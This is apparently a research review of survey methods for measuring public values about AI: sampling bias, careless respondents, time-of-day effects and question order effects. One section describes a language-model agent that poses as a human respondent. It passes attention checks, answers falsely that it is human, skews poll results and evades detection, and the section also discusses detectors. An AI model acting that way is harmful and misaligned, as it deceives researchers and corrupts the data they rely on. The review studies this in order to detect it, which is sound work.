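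Bradley and colleagues could explain only part of this. After weighting, people without a college degree were still under-represented in Delphi–Facebook by nearly 20 points, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. A comparison with the census would have revealed that gap, but not the problem with the Household Pulse. Its organisers had weighted it on combinations of education, age, sex and state, and of race, age, sex and state, yet its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. The researchers suggest political partisanship as a possible further cause, since other studies have linked it both to vaccination and to answering surveys.

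Neither of the two large surveys reliably tracked change or compared groups, although biased surveys are often defended as still useful for both. Their errors grew from a few percentage points in January to 14 and 17 in May, so both exaggerated the rise in vaccination. They also ranked the states poorly in March. On a scale where 1 means the same order as the CDC's and 0 means no relation, Delphi–Facebook scored 0.31 and the Household Pulse 0.26. By May, these scores had risen to 0.78 and 0.74, which shows that a survey can get better at ranking places while getting worse at estimating the overall level.

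*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply, accepts that large surveys don't solve every problem but objects to judging a survey by ρ. It argues that the framework doesn't account for errors other than sampling bias and can't show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. The first objection depends partly on how ρ is interpreted. Bradley and colleagues define ρ as capturing bias from any source, so a respondent who falsely claims to be vaccinated also affects it. But ρ doesn't distinguish false answers from missing people, so a developer who finds a large ρ still has to find the cause. The objection about trends is weaker for these months, given how the errors grew, although it may hold for surveys of things that change more slowly.

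Similar tests elsewhere support the main finding. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared a survey that had a median of 25,000 respondents with one that had 2,700. The larger survey overestimated vaccination by an average of 37 percentage points, and the smaller by 14. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 surveys of people aged 18 to 59. The median error was 9.8 points, and 29 surveys differed significantly from the official rate, 24 of which overestimated it. Eight surveys that began by June 2021 had a median error of only 2.6 points.

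These errors concern a fact that respondents knew and could report with a yes or no. It is uncertain how far they carry over to values. A preference about chatbots might be only weakly related to taking part in a survey, which would make the error smaller, but there is no official count to check this against.

### Detecting careless and fraudulent respondents

The comparisons so far assume that each answer reflects what a person thinks. Careless answers break that assumption and can create apparent support for views that hardly anyone holds. If 10 per cent of people really agree with a statement and 20 per cent of respondents click "agree" on everything, the survey will show 28 per cent agreement.

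Researchers commonly look for answers given too quickly, long runs of the same answer, and failures on instructed items such as "Choose strongly disagree for this item". In *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, Kay (2025) tested how well these checks work, using 27 pairs of contradictory statements. Anyone who agrees with "I talk a lot" should disagree with "I rarely talk", so the two answers should be negatively correlated across a group of attentive people. Kay gave the statements to 100 people on Prolific, 100 on a similar platform called Connect, and 400 on MTurk, as well as to another 600 MTurk workers who had each completed more than 500 tasks with an approval rate above 95 per cent.

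On Connect, 21 of the 27 pairs had a clear negative correlation, and on Prolific 23 did. In both MTurk groups, 26 of the 27 pairs had a clear positive correlation. The only exception was the pair about being a Democrat and being a Republican, which also lacked the expected negative correlation. For the two statements about talking, the correlation was −0.48 on Prolific and +0.46 among the unfiltered MTurk workers.

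Random clicking would have pulled the correlations towards zero, so it can't explain positive ones. Kay attributes these to careless people's tendency to stick to one part of the scale. Someone who clicks "strongly agree" throughout gives high scores to both statements in a pair, while someone who clicks "neutral" throughout gives both middling scores. Across many such people, a higher score on one statement goes with a higher score on its opposite. A researcher using such data could wrongly conclude that people who prize obedience also prize independence, when the correlation came from people who hadn't read either question.

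The usual checks did not solve the problem. Kay excluded anyone who averaged under two seconds per item, gave the same answer to more than half of the items in a row, or failed at least two of four instructed items. This removed 47 per cent of the unfiltered MTurk workers, but 18 of the 27 pairs were still positively correlated among the rest. Among the experienced workers, the checks removed 61 per cent and left seven positive pairs and only one negative pair. The higher failure rate among workers with good records suggests that clients often approve careless work. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* used the same entry requirement as Kay's experienced group.

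Kay concludes that the average MTurk dataset cannot be trusted and suggests that researchers stop using the platform. Prolific and Connect performed well enough by comparison to justify avoiding MTurk for new work on values. But Kay collected all four samples in 2024, so they don't discredit all the data gathered on MTurk in earlier years. The results also support including a few pairs of contradictory statements in any survey, because these pairs need no outside benchmark and are harder to pass by accident than an instructed item. Contradictory statements rarely fit in rating tasks, but researchers can repeat an item and check whether the rater makes the same choice.

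Some bad answers come from organised fraud. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes people around the world sharing advice on getting into paid surveys and buying and selling MTurk worker accounts on Facebook. One researcher it quotes says that apparent bots are often people in other countries who speak little English. These people are worse for a value profile than careless respondents, because researchers record their false ages and countries and may give their answers extra weight if they seem to come from a group with few respondents.

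### AI agents and people who use AI

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, showed that a language model can complete a survey on its own and pass for an attentive human. One part of his program read the questions from the web page and entered the answers, moving the mouse and making plausible typing mistakes. The other part, OpenAI's o4-mini model, chose answers that fit its earlier ones and an invented person's age, education, income and other traits. The program passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. When asked to type 17 if human or the first digits of pi if an AI, it typed 17 every time.

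The program imitated human respondents imperfectly. It named 74.8 per cent of US state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers too high for typical respondents, and it refused to endorse two statements on a scale measuring desire for chaos. But its answers were coherent enough to pass checks for carelessness, and it could follow an instruction to push a poll's results in a chosen direction. In the running example, if a tenth of otherwise representative responses came from agents that always chose the direct answer, support for that answer would rise from 45 to 50.5 per cent.

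Westwood showed what an agent can do, and said that no precise measure of AI fraud existed. In *Reply to Westwood*, a letter that the journal rejected, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that he confused three things: people who use AI to help with their answers, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them a link, and agents that stay on a panel undetected. Only the last would threaten panels at scale, and such an agent would need to build an account history and pass identity and device checks. Rothschild and colleagues also object that Westwood withheld his code. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the outcome. But the distinction is sound, and Westwood's experiments did not test agents that stay on a panel undetected.

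Later field tests have produced different estimates of how common AI agents are. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 preprint led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, covered 5,200 respondents on 10 platforms. Its detector flagged 11 to 16 per cent of responses on MTurk and at most 1 per cent elsewhere. The flagged responses were poor and looked more like those of scripted bots than of language models. Differences in quality between human respondents on different types of platform were several times larger than the effects of agents or AI assistance.

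Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that in trials Prolific's detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. That is good evidence, but with so few trials the true error rate could be about 2 per cent, and the five AI systems tested may have been easier to catch than one built to evade detection. Prolific also funded the study, and Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify the results because the company has not released the tool.

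Another preprint, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found that 6 to 41 per cent of participants failed its tests for AI agents, depending on which of seven platforms they came from. Among people tested in person, 2.4 per cent failed. If that rate also applied online and the tests caught every agent, agents would make up about 4 to 40 per cent of participants. But people watched by a researcher may take more care than people at home, so some of those who failed online may be distracted humans. Both preprints found that the choice of platform matters a great deal, but they do not settle whether agents are rare on the better platforms.

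The evidence that people use AI to help them answer is stronger. A review, *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, puts reported use at close to a third in writing-heavy crowd work. This matters most when people have to propose rules in a consultation or explain a choice in a rating task, because their answers may then express the model's values. Researchers often rely on instinct to spot AI use. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers said they had seen AI-written responses. The most common clue was an AI-like writing style, and only five had used automated detectors.

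*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) tested text-only detectors on responses to three real surveys. The detectors easily caught simple AI use but did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole respondent. Patterns in how each respondent behaved across the survey still revealed these agents. A method combining several of these signs needed only a few examples, and it was 14 percentage points more likely on average than the best existing detector to rank an AI response as more suspicious than a human one. Wang and colleagues warn that careful prompting can defeat any single sign.

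Researchers can also record what happens in the browser, which is cheaper. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that copying and pasting was a relatively reliable sign of AI use, and recommends tracking keystrokes and asking participants directly whether they used AI. The agents in its tests often said they were AI and refused surveys meant for humans. Westwood's agent lied because he had instructed it to behave like a human, so a direct question will catch a careless user's agent but probably not a fraudster's. Keystroke records have a similar limit, since his agent typed its answers one character at a time.

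### Differences on traits that nobody measured

None of these methods can detect a difference on a trait that nobody recorded and that is unrelated to anything they did record. Suppose A in the example is people who feel comfortable confiding in a machine, B is people who don't, and the survey never asked about this. If comfort is unrelated to age, sex, education or voting, the sample can match the census and every benchmark question. If comfortable people are as common among late participants as among early ones, the two halves will agree. Even if all 1,000 respondents are attentive humans who each supply the same amount of data, the survey will still show 52.5 per cent instead of 45.

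The vaccination surveys could be checked against a count of doses, which would reveal such a difference whatever its cause. No such count exists for values, but researchers can calculate how large a hidden difference would have to be to change their conclusion. For example, a reported majority of 52.5 per cent would fall to 50 if the sample contained 10 points too many people from a group whose support was 25 points higher than everyone else's. Researchers have to judge whether such a group exists until a survey asks about the trait that defines it.

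## Do the hour and day of collection change the answers?

The time of collection can change a study's results in two ways. First, different people are available at different hours. A study that opens at two o'clock on a Tuesday and is full by three can include only people who are free then, and few surveys ask whether respondents usually are. Second, the same person may answer differently late in the day, because sleepiness builds up with time spent awake and alertness follows its own daily cycle.

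Researchers need to know whether evening answers differ from morning ones because different people gave them or because the same person answers differently at night. The remedy for the first problem is a better mix of people. That won't fix the second, so researchers have to decide which of a person's answers the value profile should describe.

### How a result can change when nobody's opinion does

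Suppose that 50 per cent of employed people and 60 per cent of everyone else agree with a statement, whatever the hour. If 40 per cent of the people in a daytime batch are employed, agreement is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 60 = 56 per cent. If 70 per cent of an evening batch are employed, agreement is 53 per cent. The 3-point drop comes from who answered, not from anyone changing their mind. It equals the 30-point difference in the share of employed people multiplied by the 10-point difference in opinion.

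Suppose the evening also makes everyone 3 points less likely to agree. Agreement falls to 47 per cent among employed people and 57 per cent among the rest, and the evening batch as a whole falls to 50 per cent, 6 points below the daytime batch. If the survey asked about employment, researchers can weight the evening batch so that employed people count for 40 per cent of it, as in the daytime batch. This raises evening agreement to 53 per cent, 3 points below the daytime batch.

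The remaining drop is a change within people only if employed people who answer in the evening resemble those who answer during the day. They may differ, since employed people who are free at two in the afternoon may work nights or part-time.

### Who takes part at different hours

In one test, researchers recruited 2,336 people on MTurk in 84 sessions launched around the clock in November and December. Each session closed after an hour or once 30 people had accepted. Participants made decisions involving real money. In one game, each received 40 cents and chose how much to pass to another player, knowing that the researchers would double it. In another, they could spend up to ten cents to punish someone for how they had split 50 cents. They also chose between smaller sums soon and larger sums later.

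These choices, which measured how people treated each other and weighed the future, did not differ detectably between day and night or between weekdays and weekends. But people who took part at night were less conscientious and more neurotic, people who took part at weekends were less reflective, and both groups had less experience of online studies.

That is reassuring about large effects but not small ones. Comparing two equal halves of a sample that size would usually detect a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations, or 6 percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question. It could easily miss a 3-point change like the one in the example.

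Moss, in *Does It Matter What Time of Day a Survey Is Sent Out?*, describes two MTurk studies that also found personality differences by time of day. Both were run by CloudResearch, a company that sells recruitment tools. The first sampled people at 6 a.m. or 8.30 p.m. and found significant differences on every trait measured except perfectionism. The second sampled people at 5 a.m., 1.30 p.m. and 12.30 a.m., controlled for the day of the week and the participant's time zone, and found largely similar results. CloudResearch has a commercial interest in this finding because one of its tools spreads a study over the day, but the higher neuroticism among night-time participants in the 2,336-person study is consistent with it.

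*Time of Day Selection Bias on Online Platforms*, a conference abstract by Fordsham, Litman and Robinson (2017), reports that morning and evening participants differed in traits including hedonism, anxiety, procrastination and compulsive internet use. Some values surveys treat hedonism as a separate value, so a profile built from such a survey could depend on the hour the survey ran.

*Intertemporal Differences Among MTurk Workers* reports small but important demographic differences by time of day and minimal ones by day of the week, but *A Study of daily sample composition on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2014) found almost none. It posted the same survey at about 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. every day for a week and collected 50 responses each time. After poor responses were removed, country, income, education and age did not differ significantly by hour or day. The proportion of men varied significantly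 by day, from 36 to 57 per cent (*p* = .03). But because five traits were tested against both hour and day, there was roughly a 40 per cent chance of at least one significant result even if nothing differed.

The smaller study had roughly 250 people at each hour, so a gap of less than about 9 points on an evenly split trait would not have reached significance. People aged 26 to 35 made up 32.4 per cent of its morning respondents and 44.5 per cent of its evening respondents, yet the test on age as a whole was not significant. The two results are therefore compatible, and small differences by hour are more likely than none.

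Political opinion seems to vary little by hour. SurveyMonkey's *Who responds to online surveys at each hour of the day?* covers 219,431 people who answered its polls in the five weeks before the 2016 US presidential election. On weekdays, people responded at almost the same times regardless of sex, race or education, and adults under 35 started only slightly later than others. Republicans and Democrats also followed similar patterns, as did Clinton and Trump supporters. But most people have decided how to vote by a few weeks before an election, and their views on how a chatbot should behave may be less settled.

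The large difference was in the device people used. On weekdays, people who answered during the day were more likely to use a computer, and those who answered in the late afternoon or evening were more likely to use a phone. This could matter for rating tasks, because two long AI responses are harder to compare on a small screen. An apparent effect of the hour might then come from the device.

There is less evidence on the day of the week. *A Possible Solution to Contradictory Findings* (Gentry, 2025) reports that *Time-of-day and day-of-week variations in Amazon Mechanical Turk survey responses* (Binder, 2022) found Saturday participants more likely than others to answer questions objectively. If so, either a different kind of person takes surveys on Saturdays or people answer more carefully when they are not at work, and comparing days alone can't show which.

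Most of this evidence was collected on MTurk before its data quality became a serious concern. People on other platforms may work at different times, and vendors' raters may work fixed shifts.

### Early and late participants

The effect of serial position, meaning how early or late a person takes part in a data collection, is easy to mistake for an effect of the hour. If a study opens at 9 a.m. and fills by 9 p.m., its first participants answer in the morning and its last in the evening. Keen, experienced workers also tend to take part first, partly because many MTurk workers sort available tasks by date and see new ones at the top. *Intertemporal Differences Among MTurk Workers* found that participants' demographics varied with serial position, both over the whole collection and within individual batches.

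In the 2,336-person study, behaviour varied with the order in which people took part, but not with the hour. Earlier participants were more experienced, more reflective and more agreeable than later ones, but less charitable. Stopping after the first few hundred people would have made MTurk workers look less generous than they did in the full sample.

The time of year could also explain this result. The early sessions ran in mid-November and the late ones from 8 to 15 December, when many people are thinking about Christmas and charities are asking for donations. Late participants may have been more generous people, or the same kind of people at a more generous time of year. Collecting the data in two separate weeks helped separate serial position from the hour, but it confounded serial position with the season.

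### Are people more honest in the morning?

In *The Morning Morality Effect*, Kouchaki and Smith (2014) made the best-known claim that moral behaviour changes during the day. They argued that self-control tires with use, like a muscle, so ordinary decisions leave people less able to resist temptation by the afternoon. In four experiments, they gave people a chance to earn more money by lying.

| Task | People analysed | Who chose the session? | Morning | Afternoon | Difference in standard deviations |
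|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report which side of a square has more dots | 62 students | Participants | 20.1 false reports out of 34 | 24.3 | 0.5 |
| Same task, then a word puzzle | 62 students | Participants | 15.7 false reports out of 34 | 19.9 | 0.8 |
| Send a true or false message to a partner | 102 MTurk workers | Researchers, at random | 43% lied | 65% lied | 0.5 |
| Report how many number puzzles were solved | 48 MTurk workers | Researchers, at random | 2.6 false claims out of 10 | 4.5 | 0.7 |

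In the student experiments, less honest people may have signed up for afternoon sessions. Kouchaki and Smith recognised this and randomly assigned people to morning or afternoon in the two online experiments. This makes the online results more convincing, but the samples were small. The 22-point difference in lying has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 40 points. Also, 27 of the 130 people assigned a time in the message experiment did not come back for it, which could have made the two groups less alike.

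Gunia and colleagues replied in 2014 that the effect of the hour depends on a person's chronotype, their natural tendency towards early or late hours. The Association for Psychological Science's *Virtuous Rhythms* describes an experiment in which about one in five early risers exaggerated their scores, against well over half of evening people. In a second experiment, some people did the task in the morning and others in the evening. Early risers cheated more in the evening, as Kouchaki and Smith would predict, but evening people tended to cheat more in the morning. Fox News' *Morning person?* reports 48 business students in the first experiment and about 200 people overall, so these samples were small too.

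Later tests have not clearly supported either account. *Molecular insights into chronotype and time-of-day effects on decision-making* (2016) tested 72 people and found somewhat more cheating in the afternoon, but the difference was not significant (*p* = .08). The effect of the hour did not depend on chronotype when it was measured by a questionnaire, but it did when chronotype was measured by the activity of genes that regulate the body clock. Only about two dozen people had the gene measurement, however, and that result was barely significant (*p* = .04).

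The broadest evidence comes from a conference poster, *No effect of time of day on dishonest behavior* (Jiang, Gong and colleagues, 2021). The researchers randomly assigned people to a morning or an afternoon session. Among 315 students, dishonesty was higher in the afternoon, as predicted (*p* = .046). Among 559 men with criminal convictions, who did a different task, it was higher in the morning (*p* = .052). The researchers then combined 32 samples totalling 6,792 people. The average effect was 0.056 standard deviations towards more honesty in the morning, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.025 to 0.136.

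If about half of people would lie in a given task, an effect of 0.056 standard deviations means roughly 3 more liars per 100 people in the afternoon, and the top of the interval means about 7. The effects in Kouchaki and Smith's original experiments were between four and six times the top of that interval, so a general effect of the size they reported is very unlikely.

The near-zero average doesn't refute the chronotype account, because early risers and evening people could change in opposite directions and the changes could cancel out. A proper test would randomly assign many people of each type to different hours. All of these experiments measured whether people lied for small sums. People can lie more in the afternoon and still say that honesty matters, so the results don't show whether the values people state in a survey change over the day.

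### How to detect an effect of time

To test whether the hour or day affects answers, a project needs to record when each person started and finished, in that person's local time. Otherwise, a project with raters in several countries can mistake a difference between countries for a difference between hours. When it is 9 a.m. in New York, it is mid-afternoon in Paris and evening in India. If all times are recorded on one clock, preferences could appear to change during the day only because one country's raters had logged off and another's had logged on. Invitation times are a poor substitute for start times because people may respond hours later.

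Researchers also have to separate the effect of the hour from that of the date. Gentry studied 250,803 text messages inviting people in one US state to take a survey, and found that neither the hour nor the day made a significant difference to the response rate once he controlled for the month. Overall, 2.94 per cent of the morning texts and 2.06 per cent of the evening texts led to a completed survey, but the research firm had sent all its evening texts in July and most of its morning texts in August, when people were more likely to respond at any hour. Within July, the rates were 2.14 per cent for mornings and 2.06 per cent for evenings. Gentry studied response rates, but researchers can also mistake an effect of the date for an effect of the hour when they compare answers, for example if a news story about AI breaks between two batches.

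Randomisation can prevent such confusion. If researchers release each batch at a random time, over enough days, they can measure how much the hour changes the overall result. That figure combines any change in who takes part with any change within people. To isolate the change within people, researchers have to recruit everyone first and then randomly assign each person to an hour, as Kouchaki and Smith did online. Even then, some people will drop out because they can't make their assigned hour, so researchers should check that the groups are still similar.

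Asking the same people twice is more precise because stable differences between people cancel out. Half should answer first in the morning and half first in the evening, or any effect of having seen the questions before will look like an effect of the hour. Drop-out is again the main practical difficulty. The 2014 MTurk study collected 700 responses in its first week, some of them from repeat participants. When it invited the same people back, it received 410 responses the next time and 353 two weeks after that.

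Repeated answers also show how much people's responses vary by chance. Researchers who followed MTurk workers across eleven experiments between 2012 and 2018 found only small differences over time in impulsivity and willingness to take risks, no larger than measurement error would produce. A difference between morning and evening answers has to be larger than this variation to be evidence that the time of day matters.

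When researchers can't randomise, they can fit a statistical model with a separate term for each possible cause:

$$y_i = \alpha + \beta_{\text{hour}(i)} + \gamma_{\text{day}(i)} + \delta s_i + \theta x_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here *y* is person *i*'s answer, α is a baseline, β and γ are the shifts associated with the local hour and the day, *s* is serial position, *x* stands for traits such as employment, and ε is what the model leaves unexplained. Fitting the model with and without *x* shows how much of an apparent time effect comes from the mix of people. In the extended example, adding employment to the model would change the evening term from −6 points to −3.

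The model can separate the effect of the hour from that of serial position only if people at similar positions answer at different hours. In a study that opens once and fills the same day, people later in the queue also answer later in the day, so no analysis can tell which of the two mattered. If some batches open in the morning and others in the evening, both kinds of batch have early and late participants, and the model can estimate the two effects separately. To test the chronotype account, researchers would also have to ask people whether they are early risers and let the effect of the hour differ between chronotypes.

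Sample size limits all these methods. With 1,000 people in each batch, the difference between two percentages near 50 typically varies by 2.2 points by chance alone, so a study would usually miss a true difference of 3 points. Detecting it four times out of five would take more than 4,000 people per batch.

### Time effects in AI preference data

No published study appears to have tested whether people's choices between AI responses depend on the hour, the day or a comparison's place in the sequence. The survey evidence suggests that any general effect would be small, but it could be larger in rating tasks, which can last much longer than a short survey. Someone who has been reading AI responses for an hour may start to prefer shorter ones. If most raters began work at the same time, this would look like an effect of the hour of day.

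A developer could test this directly with a simple experiment. They could choose a few hundred pairs of responses, randomly assign each rater to see some in the morning and others in the evening, and repeat some pairs at the other time of day. Comparing morning and evening answers would show whether preferences shift on average, and the repeated pairs would show how often the same person changes their mind. Randomising the order of the pairs within each session would keep tiredness from the task itself separate from the time of day.

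To run a similar test on existing data, outsiders would need the time of every judgement, the rater's time zone and an identifier linking each rater's judgements. Community Alignment has such an identifier, so timestamps would make it possible to compare a rater's morning and evening choices. Anthropic's 2022 dataset has no identifier, so that comparison would be impossible even with timestamps.

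## How do earlier questions change later answers?

In 1948, pollsters asked Americans whether the United States should let Communist reporters in to send news home, and 37 per cent said yes. When they first asked other Americans whether a Communist country like Russia should admit American reporters, 73 per cent said yes to letting in the Communist reporters. Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018) describe this experiment in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* before repeating two others from the same tradition. The extra question gave people no new facts, but the 36-point difference is far larger than any known effect of the hour or day.

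### How one question affects the next

An earlier question can change a later answer by bringing a consideration to mind. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* cites a December 2008 poll in which 78 per cent of Americans said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country. The figure was 88 per cent when pollsters had just asked about George W. Bush's performance as president. Respondents already knew Bush was president, but the extra question made them more likely to think of him when they judged the country.

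An earlier answer can also create pressure to be consistent. Someone who has just said that Russia should admit American reporters would seem unfair if she then said that America should not admit Russian ones. Survey researchers call this the norm of even-handedness. It can push people toward either yes or no, because someone who said no to the first question has a reason to say no to the second.

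An earlier item can set a standard for judging the next one. A block of metal feels light to someone who has just put down a much heavier one, and people's ratings of a face depend on how attractive the previous face was. Survey researchers call the effect contrast when it makes the two items seem further apart, and assimilation when it makes them seem closer together.

Finally, people may leave out what they have already said. In conversation, people don't expect to be asked the same question twice, so they assume that a similar question means something different. Schuman and Presser, whose 1981 book is the classic collection of such experiments, asked Americans in 1979 whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to have a legal abortion. When this question came first, 60.7 per cent said yes, compared with 48.1 per cent when it followed a question about abortion where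 there is a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby. People who had already answered about defects may have assumed that the second question concerned only healthy pregnancies.

Contrast could produce the same drop, because wanting no more children may seem a weaker reason just after a question about a serious defect. If people are instead setting defects aside, they are answering a narrower question, and both percentages can be correct. If contrast is responsible, they are answering the same question by a different standard, and a researcher has to decide which standard the value profile should reflect. In 1985, other researchers asked people to explain their answers about the married woman, and nobody mentioned birth defects, which counts against the idea that people were setting them aside.

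### The classic experiments, repeated in twelve countries

Schuman and Presser's abortion result came from only 293 people, so the true drop could have been anywhere from about 1 to 24 points. Between 2013 and 2015, Stark and colleagues asked both questions in 14 probability samples across the United States and 11 other countries. The table gives some of their results for the question about a married woman who wants no more children.

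| | Yes, when asked first | Yes, when asked after the question on defects | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1979 | 60.7% | 48.1% | −12.6 |
| United States, Gallup | 65.0% | 54.8% | −10.2 |
| United States, second sample | 56.3% | 50.8% | −5.5 (not significant) |
| United Kingdom | 76.8% | 64.1% | −12.7 |
| Netherlands | 72.7% | 60.8% | −11.9 |
| Germany, first of two samples | 80.2% | 59.6% | −20.6 |
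| Norway | 85.9% | 75.2% | −10.7 |
| Sweden | 93.4% | 90.0% | −3.4 |
| Japan | 41.2% | 42.9% | +1.7 (not significant) |

The effect ran in one direction. Asking about the married woman first changed support for abortion in cases of a serious defect by at most 3.5 points in any sample, and only the change in Norway was statistically significant.

Japan was the only country without a drop. It was also the only one where interviewers questioned everyone face to face, and the Japanese translation asked whether an abortion would be "OK" rather than whether it should be legally possible. Either difference, or something about Japanese culture, could explain the result.

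The Scandinavian results are harder to explain. Both accounts require people to see a defect as a much better reason for abortion than not wanting more children. But in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, the two reasons had about equal support when each question came first, and the order effect appeared anyway. Stark and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no question may be too coarse to reveal the difference, since people can say yes to both reasons while finding one much stronger. A rating scale could have tested this, but the experiment didn't include one.

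Their other experiment repeated a 1947 Gallup test of even-handedness, which Schuman and Ludwig reported in 1983. Respondents said whether labour unions should be allowed to spend money to help elect or defeat political candidates, and whether businesses should.

| | Which question came first? | Yes for unions | Yes for businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1947 | Unions | 23.2% | 23.6% |
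| United States, 1947 | Businesses | 16.3% | 13.3% |
| United States, 2014 | Unions | 43.4% | 43.1% |
| United States, 2014 | Businesses | 37.8% | 37.0% |

Within each row, people treated unions and businesses almost alike, with the second answer staying close to the level set by the first. A survey that used only one order would have found that Americans barely distinguish between the two. Comparing answers to whichever question came first shows that Americans favoured unions by about 10 points in 1947 and 6 in 2014.

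If even-handedness explains this, the effect should appear only where people already prefer one side. Seven of the eleven new samples showed a clear preference, and the expected effect appeared in six of them. In Denmark and Taiwan, where businesses were more popular, asking about businesses first raised support for unions by 5.2 points. The exception was Iceland, where unions were less popular but support for them did not change. The four samples without a clear preference, two from Germany and one each from Norway and Sweden, showed no significant effect.

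That is good evidence for the explanation, because it correctly predicted both where the effect would appear and where it would not. The Norwegian result is less clear, because unions led there by 4.4 points, just short of statistical significance, and both answers shifted slightly in the direction that even-handedness predicts. A larger Norwegian sample might have shown a small effect.

Question order affected differences between countries less than it affected the level of support within each country. Across countries, answers to a question when it came first correlated at 0.91 to 0.99 with answers when it came second, and Stark and colleagues conclude that researchers comparing countries would reach nearly identical conclusions from either order. But two countries can still switch places when the correlation is this high. Support in the German sample above was 7.5 points higher than in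 the Netherlands when the question about the married woman came first, but 1.2 points lower when it came second.

Other studies have often failed to detect order effects. A 2014 project repeated the reporter experiment in 36 samples, usually with North Korea in place of the Communist countries, and found a significant effect in only 36 per cent of them. Stark and colleagues point out that 28 of those samples had fewer than 150 people, too few to detect anything but a very large effect, and that the combined data showed a clear effect. Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, asked 874 members of a German online panel about political solidarity with Germany and with Europe, and order made no detectable difference. With about 437 people per order, a shift on a yes-or-no question near 50 per cent would have had to be roughly 9 points to have a good chance of being detected.

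### Moore's four patterns

In 2002, Moore reviewed Gallup experiments in which the two halves of a national sample answered the same two questions in opposite orders, and described four patterns. The figures below come from a reanalysis by Wang and Busemeyer (2013), *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, which left out people who answered neither yes nor no. Each arrow runs from the percentage when the item came first to the percentage when it came second.

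| Pattern | What did Gallup ask? | One item | The other item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: the gap narrows | Is he honest and trustworthy? | Bill Clinton, 53 → 59 | Al Gore, 76 → 67 |
| Contrast: the gap widens | Is he honest and trustworthy? | Newt Gingrich, 48 → 41 | Bob Dole, 69 → 71 |
| Additive: both rise | Do many or almost all of one race dislike the other? | White people, 42 → 54 | Black people, 46 → 56 |
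| Subtractive: both fall | Should he be eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame? | Pete Rose, 66 → 54 | Joe Jackson, 48 → 36 |

The questions in the first two rows had the same wording but produced opposite patterns. Moore attributes the first pattern to people seeing Clinton and Gore, then president and vice-president, as similar. A designer therefore can't predict the direction of an effect without knowing how respondents see the relationship between the two items.

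The evidence for contrast is the weakest of the four. Gingrich's 7-point fall is just short of statistical significance among people who answered yes or no, and Dole's rise of less than 3 points could easily be due to chance. Before each Hall of Fame question, respondents also heard why the player was ineligible, Rose for gambling and Jackson for taking gamblers' money to fix the 1919 World Series. Support for the second player may have fallen partly because people had by then heard about two scandals.

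### Education and moral expertise

It's unclear whether education protects people from these effects. It might, because more educated people may be more likely to think of fairness while answering about unions, which would leave them nothing new to consider when they reach the question about businesses. But of the 44 tests that Stark and colleagues ran on the questions about political spending, only two showed a significant difference by education, about as many as chance would produce. For the abortion questions, three of 56 did. When they pooled all the abortion samples, the effect was slightly weaker among more educated people, at the edge of significance. A 1996 analysis of four earlier experiments on even-handedness had found stronger effects among less educated people.

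Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested people with more relevant training. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they gave professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. Some pairs contrasted diverting a trolley with pushing someone in front of it. Others contrasted causing harm with allowing it, or careless acts that ended well with similar acts that ended badly. Order changed the philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's. It also changed which general principles the philosophers later endorsed, including the doctrine of the double effect, which holds that harm is easier to justify as a side effect than as the means to an end.

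Their follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), found that order effects were no smaller among philosophers who knew the trolley problem, claimed a stable opinion about it or claimed expertise on it. Making participants wait and encouraging them to consider other versions of the case did not reduce the effects either.

The shift in principles matters for public consultations, which collect rules as well as verdicts. If people judge a series of cases and then write or score rules, as they did in OpenAI's 2025 consultation, their rules or scores may partly reflect the order of the cases.

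### Testing two orders against each other

The standard test for order effects is a split-ballot experiment. Researchers randomly assign half of the respondents to answer question A before question B and the other half to answer B before A, then compare the two groups' answers to each question. Comparing answers to A and B within one group would mix the effect of order with the real difference between the questions.

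Suppose 385 people answer B first and 50 per cent say yes, while 385 others answer it after A and 60 per cent say yes. The difference between two such groups typically varies by about 3.6 points through chance alone, so a 10-point gap is 2.8 times the typical chance variation and clearly significant. The number needed in each group is

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

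where the two *p* values are the true shares saying yes in each order. The constant 7.85 gives the experiment 80 per cent power at the usual 5 per cent significance level, meaning that four out of five experiments of this size would detect the difference. A change from 50 to 60 per cent requires about 385 people per order, and a change from 50 to 55 per cent about 1,560. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the sample. The 2014 samples with fewer than 75 people per order could reliably detect only shifts of about 23 points or more.

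Testing whether order affects two groups differently requires an even larger sample. Detecting an order effect that is 10 points larger among graduates than among non-graduates takes about 3,100 people, half of them graduates, compared with 770 for a 10-point effect in the whole sample. This is one reason to be cautious about the null results on education in the smaller countries.

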